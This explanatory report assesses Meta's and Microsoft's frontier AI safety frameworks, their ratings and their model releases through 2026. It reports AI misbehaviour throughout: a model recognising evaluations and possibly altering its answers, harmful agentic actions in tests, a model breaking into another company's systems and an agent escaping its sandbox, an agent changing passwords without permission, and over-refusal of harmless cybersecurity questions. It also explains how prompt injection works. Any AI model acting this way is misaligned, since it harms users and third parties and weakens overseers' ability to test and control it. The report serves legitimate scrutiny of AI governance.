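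Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta had gained "serious ground" since SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, in which Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. At least part of this gain may come from a change in method. In 2024 SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers, but from 2025 it counted only the framework. This would have helped a company with a detailed framework and less safety research.

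#### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly because they had the most capable models. Microsoft was not among them. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

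Meta's safety grades have improved since it published a framework. In December 2024, two months before the framework came out, Meta got an F both overall and for safety frameworks, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July 2025, it got a D overall and a D+ for frameworks. By July 2026 it had a D+ overall and a C- for frameworks, and had moved from sixth place to fourth. It still had an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or surpass people.

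The reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also criticised the framework for giving the board no power over deployment and for not disclosing thresholds. The complaint about thresholds is only partly fair, because the 2026 version includes example figures.

Meta's grade for its framework rose in the same edition in which reviewers accused the company of backsliding on its promise to pause. These judgments are compatible because the new version covers more risks in more detail, and the halting rule is only one part of it. This suggests that a company can weaken its most demanding promise and still improve its rating by adding enough detail elsewhere.

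The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers are deeply worried about advanced AI. This probably makes the grades harsher but is less likely to affect the comparison between companies or the trend over time. The institute also relies mostly on what companies publish and cannot check whether their claims are true.

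Meta replied to the institute's survey, as did four of the other eight companies. Neither Axios nor Semafor quotes a response from Meta or Microsoft to the ratings. Other companies have objected. Google DeepMind said SaferAI's report didn't take all of the company's safety work into account, which is true because SaferAI deliberately assessed only frameworks. The French developer Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. Meta could say the same about its open models, but customers can also remove safeguards.

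#### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. Microsoft met 22 of them and Meta met 20, while the average for all sixteen companies was 16. Two of the researchers separately judged whether each company met each criterion. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

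The largest gap between the two companies was in protecting model weights from theft, where Microsoft tied for the best score and Meta scored zero. Meta had published the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect, and the researchers say some of the commitments didn't suit every signatory.

These figures measure public evidence of conduct, so a company that kept a promise without writing about it scored zero. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even if the company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

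The seven companies that signed the voluntary commitments first, including Meta and Microsoft, scored an average of 69% on them, and the eight that joined two months later averaged about 45%. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the promises were closer to what it already did. If so, governments may learn something about a company's existing habits from its voluntary commitments, but the commitments may not change those habits much. The scores would also be a poor guide to whether companies will follow their halting rules, because giving up a valuable product costs far more than red-teaming a model or publishing its limitations.

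*AI safety policies*, an earlier assessment from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored companies' policies against the British government's recommendations before Meta or Microsoft had a framework. Meta scored 48%. It lost most of its points on weight security and misuse prevention, the areas where publishing weights makes control hardest.

### Can a public promise bind a company anyway?

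The invented example assumes that backing out costs the company $500 million. If it cost $20 billion, the company would be better off halting, and its promise would be credible whatever its motives. Someone who thinks the frameworks are more than signals can therefore argue that reputation, the law and the company's own staff give it a lot to lose by backing out.

Concern for their reputations puts some pressure on the companies. Rating organisations now compare each new version of a framework with the last one, and journalists report the results. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying so, but a later event is consistent with his claim. In August 2026, a month after the reviewers had criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment, Zuckerberg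 promised to let the board approve the safety criteria for releases, though he may have had other reasons. But Meta's overall grade went up after it rewrote its halting rule, so the change can't have severely damaged its reputation, at least among these reviewers.

Consumer law gives a promise more force, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, including those that publish a policy and don't follow it. It has acted against both companies. In 2002 Microsoft settled charges that it had made false promises about the security and privacy of Passport, its online sign-in service. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 settlement.

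Such a case would be harder to bring over a halting rule. The Commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, and few people choose a chatbot because of what its maker would do with a future model. Consumer law also offers little protection if a company openly weakens its rule. Secretly breaking the rule might deceive the public, but publishing a weaker one first probably would not. California's SB 53 likewise lets a developer change its rule openly if it publishes its reasons.

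A framework can also help people inside the company. An engineer who wants to delay a model can point to a rule the leadership has approved, instead of persuading managers that the danger is real. Managers who want to go ahead then have to explain why the rule doesn't apply. This could happen even if the company published the framework only to please governments. The SaferAI researchers concluded that the frameworks may currently be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

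How well this works depends on whether safety staff have any authority. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of empowered trust and safety teams only at Google and Inflection. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 score sheet, *Risk Governance*, gave Meta 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, level with Anthropic and above OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but 0% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Meta's 2026 framework has since added a Director of Alignment and Risk and an anonymous reporting channel.

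Employees may still hesitate to use the channel. The reviewers for the 2026 index thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but found that its record didn't match, because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. At Microsoft, a worried employee could quote the pause rule but would first have to find out who can order a pause.

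## What have the companies done when a model came near a limit?

As far as outsiders know, neither Meta nor Microsoft has halted development of a model under its framework. Meta has found more than once that a Muse model could be high-risk without safeguards, and each time it added safeguards and released the model. It also delayed its Muse agent for several months in 2026, but probably to protect users rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Microsoft seems to have built few models that might reach its limits, and its pause rule doesn't cover the models it sells for other developers.

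Safeguards and delays cost money immediately, so they are better evidence of a company's concern than promises are. The lack of a known halt proves little, though, because neither company promised to announce one, and even a deeply worried company would have nothing to halt if none of its models had reached the threshold.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing its first framework. The release might have been revealing, because Meta published the model's weights and so gave up control of its safeguards.

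But the framework covered only models that Meta expected to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so Meta could have argued that a weaker model fell outside it. Meta also didn't promise public reports with risk ratings until 2026. Llama 4's release shows that Meta was still willing to publish weights under its first framework, but it shows very little about how Meta applied the risk levels.

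### The Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. The framework that governed the release was dated the day before. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding how it makes models, so Muse Spark must have been nearly finished when the public first saw the rules for it. Meta's staff may have settled the new thresholds much earlier, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

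In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack. Testers asked the model about laboratory work with viruses, had it find mistakes in experiments, and tested it on the practical obstacles to obtaining, producing and releasing a weapon. It did substantially better than human experts on some of the scientific tests.

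Meta gave this rating even though attackers already had a similar tool. On the tests of practical obstacles, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weights models. The best of them scored 56.3% on biological threats, against 50% for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92% on the practical side of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark was ahead only on chemical threats, by 66.7% to 53.3%. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued that its model gave attackers no significant uplift. The 2026 rules made that argument much harder, and Meta didn't make it.

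The safeguards also made Meta AI, the chatbot that runs on Muse Spark, refuse more harmless questions about cybersecurity. In its faster mode, the chatbot refused 30.3% of them, while the model alone refused 11%. The extra refusals annoy honest users, but that is a much smaller drawback than withholding the model would be.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same ratings to a version that reasons for longer and has several agents work together. The ratings changed with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July to outside developers as well as in its chatbot. The new model solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on the first attempt, up from 65.4%, and Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk.

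Muse Spark 1.1 was still well behind its rivals at more realistic attacks. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempts at the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26%. Meta could have cited that gap as a reason to rate its model lower.

| | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological risk before safeguards** | High | High |
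| **Cyber risk before safeguards** | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| **Loss-of-control risk** | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| **All three after safeguards** | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| **Dangerous biology requests refused (BioTIER)** | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| **Honesty under pressure (MASK)** | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| **Harmful actions as an agent (Agentic Misalignment)** | 47.7% | 1.1% |

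Both models easily met Meta's example standards of 80% for biology and 40% for honesty. In the last row, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just under Meta's example limit of 50% for what appears to be the same test. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 51.4%, would have failed.

Meta tested the model before launching it, so it probably knew the score when it published the limit. The 50% limit was loose, since two leading competitors scored zero, and under a stricter one, Meta would have had to explain the result or fix it before launch. This doesn't prove that Meta chose 50% to let its own model pass. Meta noted that its chatbot could not yet act as an agent, so the behaviour wasn't an immediate danger. By July Meta had almost eliminated the behaviour, at least on this test.

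### Did the releases follow the rules?

Meta broadly followed its framework. It rated each model's risk before adding safeguards, added and tested the safeguards, rated the remaining risk moderate or lower, and only then released the model widely. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the main decisions on Muse Spark's ratings, as the framework requires.

Meta postponed a full assessment of one of the gravest dangers its framework covers, that highly skilled groups could use a model to develop biological weapons with new capabilities. In April, Meta wrote that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" in this area, but that it would assess them fully when a future deployment called for it, because people could use the model only through Meta's own products. In July, Meta opened the model to outside developers, which seems like the kind of deployment that would call for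 a full assessment. But in the July report's summary of results, Meta confirmed the high rating only for the two outcomes it had already assessed.

After preliminary tests but before the final assessment, Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its product users, with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. The framework allows this. It is a sensible way to find problems before a wide release, as long as the preliminary tests are good enough to catch a dangerous model.

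Meta announced its safety report on the day it launched the model, but the report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks later. Outsiders could check the evidence in the final version only after millions of people could already use the model.

The summaries of the two reports also omit Meta's reasons for not rating either model critical, though they cover why each might be high-risk. Under the 2026 rules, the risk of theft alone can make a model critical, and a thief would have Muse Spark without the safeguards that reduced its risk. Meta lists its defences against theft, including limits on access and constant monitoring, and may have concluded that they were strong enough. The rule on halting further development depends on whether a model is critical, so Meta should have explained its judgement more fully.

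The old rules would probably not have stopped Muse Spark either, since comparable models were already available.

#### Could Muse Spark tell that it was being tested?

The low rating for loss of control is reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it normally would. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any model the group had tested before. In Meta's own tests, the model sometimes voiced a suspicion that it was being evaluated, in 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks and 2% on internal ones.

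Meta looked for effects on behaviour and found them in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. It acknowledged in a footnote that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone could not rule this out.

Meta could have withheld Apollo's finding, and publishing it gave critics an argument against Meta's ratings. This is some evidence that the people who wrote the report wanted to describe the risk accurately. It is weaker evidence about senior managers, who approved a report with awkward findings but went ahead with the launch.

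#### Muse Wonder

On 12 October Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) calls them the company's most capable models and "the next step on our scaling ladder". *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

Meta could have excused releasing earlier models such as Muse Spark 1.1, which trailed its competitors in hacking, by saying that attackers had better tools to choose from. That excuse doesn't work if Wonder was the best available, because Meta's safeguards were then protecting the public from something attackers could not simply get elsewhere. A high benchmark ranking doesn't make a model critical, but Meta's reasons for going ahead matter more for Wonder than for any of its other releases so far.

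### The Muse delay

Meta released the Muse agent, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users, in September 2026. Zuckerberg said that month that the company had held it back for several months for safety and security. If so, the delay is the most expensive precaution either company is known to have taken. Forlini reports that Muse rose to the top of Apple's App Store, that Meta plans to charge $20 or $100 a month for better versions, and that OpenAI unveiled a competing product within weeks. A few months' head start in such a market could be worth a lot of money.

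However, "safety and security" could mean protecting the world from a biological attack or protecting a user's bank password. Most of the evidence suggests the delay was about risks to users.

In a prompt injection attack, a criminal hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent may read for its user, such as a line telling it to forward private documents. In April, these attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time on one test, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta admitted that its model's defences were "still maturing". By July, the rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 0.7%. Meta could hardly have launched a good personal agent with the April model, and the improvement came in the months when the delay was probably under way.

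The order of the releases also suggests that weapons were not the reason for delaying the agent. Meta let outside developers build agents with Muse Spark 1.1 from July. It seems likely that the Muse agent used the same model, since Wonder came out only in October. If so, anyone seeking help with a weapon could already have tried the model two months earlier, and delaying the agent would not have kept the model from them.

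Meta's account of the agent's design fits this explanation. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long article by a vice president at Superintelligence Labs, aims to show readers "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice." It addresses whether the product will serve its user well.

Concern about loss of control may have contributed to the delay. Muse Spark's high rate of harmful actions as an agent was a worse problem for a product that can act than for a chatbot, and Meta reduced that rate over the same period. But an agent that resists its user's instructions is bad for business even if it could never cause a catastrophe, so the delay doesn't show whether Meta was more worried about catastrophe or about its business.

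#### Problems after the launch

Meta did not find every flaw during the delay. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (The News International, 26 September 2026) reports that Meta was adding clearer warnings to Muse after an outside researcher found a flaw that put users' sensitive personal data at risk.

A more serious allegation is that Zuckerberg pressed for an earlier release of the Muse AI agent although tests had shown that it was unsafe for users. Монахова reports this in *Цукерберг требовал ускорить запуск ИИ-агента Muse* ("Zuckerberg demanded a faster launch of the Muse AI agent"), an article on the Russian business site RB.ru. According to the article, Muse had sent people to fraudulent websites and changed passwords without permission.

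RB.ru is unlikely to have received a leak from inside Meta and was probably repeating another outlet's story. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than Meta's published test results, and a poor basis for conclusions about Zuckerberg's character.

The allegation and Zuckerberg's account of the delay could both be true. A product can come out months later than its managers first planned and still sooner than its engineers wanted. In that case, Meta would have accepted some delay because of safety concerns, but the pressure would show that it was willing to wait only so long.

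All the faults in these reports threatened individual users, and none would count as catastrophic under Meta's framework. But a chief executive who overrode his staff's objections to an unsafe consumer product might also override their objections to a dangerous model, where the evidence would be less certain and the money at stake much greater.

### The model that entered another company's systems

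On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark. Meta's spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an independent company that tests Meta's models, for giving the model internet access.

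Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors connected Meta's and Anthropic's models to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out of the test environment. On this account, Meta's model was able to attack a real target because of a configuration error, not because it escaped.

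The incident did not break Meta's halting rule. A single break-in falls far short of a catastrophic outcome as Meta defines it, and nobody has reported that the model was trying to evade human control.

It does show how much damage a model can do below Meta's thresholds. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Muse Spark could not yet complete a full attack in simulated scenarios, though it sometimes managed the early stages. Meta rated the April version's cyber risk moderate or lower partly because of results like these. A model that falls short in such tests can still do harm, because a real company may be easier to break into than a demanding test.

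The incident also exposed a weakness in how the frameworks work. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to let it try dangerous things, usually without its normal safeguards, so the test environment becomes the main protection. Meta had followed good practice by hiring an outside specialist to run the test, but the mistake still happened. With a much more capable model, the same mistake might cause serious harm before anyone had assigned a risk level.

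Meta showed little sign of unusual openness about the incident. The Information published the story as an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, so Meta may have been responding to journalists rather than volunteering the information. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" on the American broadcaster NPR. The statement did not name the company that Muse Spark had entered.

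Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish "a full retrospective". A detailed account of what went wrong, with changes to its testing procedures, would be good evidence that Meta treats such failures as warnings. In April it had also promised to describe relevant incidents in its reports on future frontier models that it gives to some users before the full release, and a break-in at a real company should count as relevant.

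### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has disclosed much less. Its most relevant model is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes as a medium-sized reasoning model. The model's developers identified harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks, and the risks of AI agents as the main dangers to test for. Microsoft first offered the model to a small group of customers and tested it further before the public preview in August.

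That account doesn't give the model a score of low, medium, high or critical for any of the capabilities in Microsoft's framework. The model may not have done well enough on general benchmarks to need the deeper tests, or it may have had them and scored low or medium. Microsoft may also have put the scores in the model's technical documentation, since it promises in its framework to publish each model's risk classification. If the model never needed the deeper tests, its release doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a dangerous one.

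Microsoft describes its image generators in far more detail. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2 by hand, for example, and concluded that the risk of violent, sexual or exploitative images was low. This assessment is separate from the framework's risk levels for weapons and cyberattacks.

The difference in detail is partly because Microsoft builds medium-sized models, which are unlikely to be the first with a dangerous ability. The company has therefore probably had little occasion to use its pause rule. This also makes it less impressive that Microsoft kept the rule unchanged in 2026, when Meta rewrote its own. Microsoft will find the rule harder to keep if Suleyman's superintelligence team succeeds.

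#### The models Microsoft sells for others

Many of the most capable models that Microsoft's customers use come from other developers, especially OpenAI. Meta rented GPT-5.4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compare it with Muse Spark. Muse Spark solved none of the ten attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 solved five of eleven in an earlier version.

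Microsoft's promise to pause covers only its own models, so any decision to halt GPT-5.4 would fall under OpenAI's framework. Microsoft could stop selling a model it considered too dangerous, but it doesn't say in its framework when it would do so.

Under this division, the strictest promise in Microsoft's framework covers the models least likely to need it. There is still a reasonable case for the division, since the developer can halt training and usually knows the model best, and two companies with different thresholds might duplicate each other's work.

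Copilot Cowork is an example of how Microsoft's general AI governance programme handles products built on such models. Because this agent sends emails, arranges meetings and carries out other office tasks, Microsoft gave it a special review for sensitive uses of AI. The reviewers looked at prompt injection, harmful content, accuracy, and tricks that make a model ignore its rules. The team then required users to approve actions that send or change anything, unless they had already given permission. Microsoft tried the agent with a limited group from March 2026 and released it generally in June. Like the Muse delay, this was a real precaution with a significant downside, and it mainly protected users and their employers.

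### How close are today's models to Microsoft's autonomy limit?

Autonomy is the area where Microsoft is most likely to face a difficult decision soon. A model reaches Microsoft's high level for autonomy when it can do a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks.

By late 2026, the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At least in programming, that is clearly beyond the few hours that Microsoft scores as medium and close to the high level. Whether the models have reached the high level depends on what Microsoft means by "a range" of tasks and "the vast majority". A model may finish a large programming project and then fail at a simpler office job that requires it to detect something on a screen.

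Meta's July report includes one measure of autonomous research, a set of AI research problems called AIRS-Bench. A score of 100 equals the best human result, and zero equals the worst working solution. GPT-5.5 scored 86, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 77. These scores can't be converted into days of work, and a benchmark with a clear goal is easier than research that requires choosing the question. But they suggest that leading models can already do a good part of what Microsoft's autonomy thresholds describe.

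If MAI-Thinking-1's successors reach the same standard, Microsoft will have to decide whether it can sell them. It could limit what the models do on their own, rewrite the definition, or rate the risk that remains under human supervision. Its choice would be much better evidence of its motives than anything it has done so far. Until then, it can sell another developer's equally autonomous model without making that choice.

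### Staff and money

Both companies pay for a lot of safety work, but the figures they publish mostly count activities rather than people or money.

Microsoft's specialist red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The company also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and it has agreements that let official American and British testing bodies examine its models. This work is the best sign in Microsoft's conduct that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, because testing for weapons does little to improve an ordinary office product. Microsoft also says it delivered responsible AI training to nearly 20,000 people, but this is less informative because the total includes customers and policymakers, and most of the training was probably about everyday risks.

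Meta's first Muse Spark report runs to more than 150 pages, and the company's staff worked with consultants who have decades of experience in defending against biological weapons. Outside groups tested the model for deception, hacking ability and resistance to manipulation. This is much more work than a convincing press release would need, but it may be no more than Meta's lawyers would want, since California can now penalise the company for failing to follow its own framework.

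Even a very large safety staff would be cheap for either company. If Meta employed 500 people on catastrophic risk at $1 million each a year, they would cost $500 million, or about a third of 1% of the $145 billion that, according to Forlini, Meta plans to spend on computing infrastructure in 2026. Meta could afford such a team as insurance even if its leaders thought the danger very unlikely.

Better measures would be how much computing power the safety staff get when product teams also want it, and how often managers accept the safety staff's advice to delay a release. Meta has publicly claimed a delay of months only for the Muse agent, and Zuckerberg has not said who asked for it.
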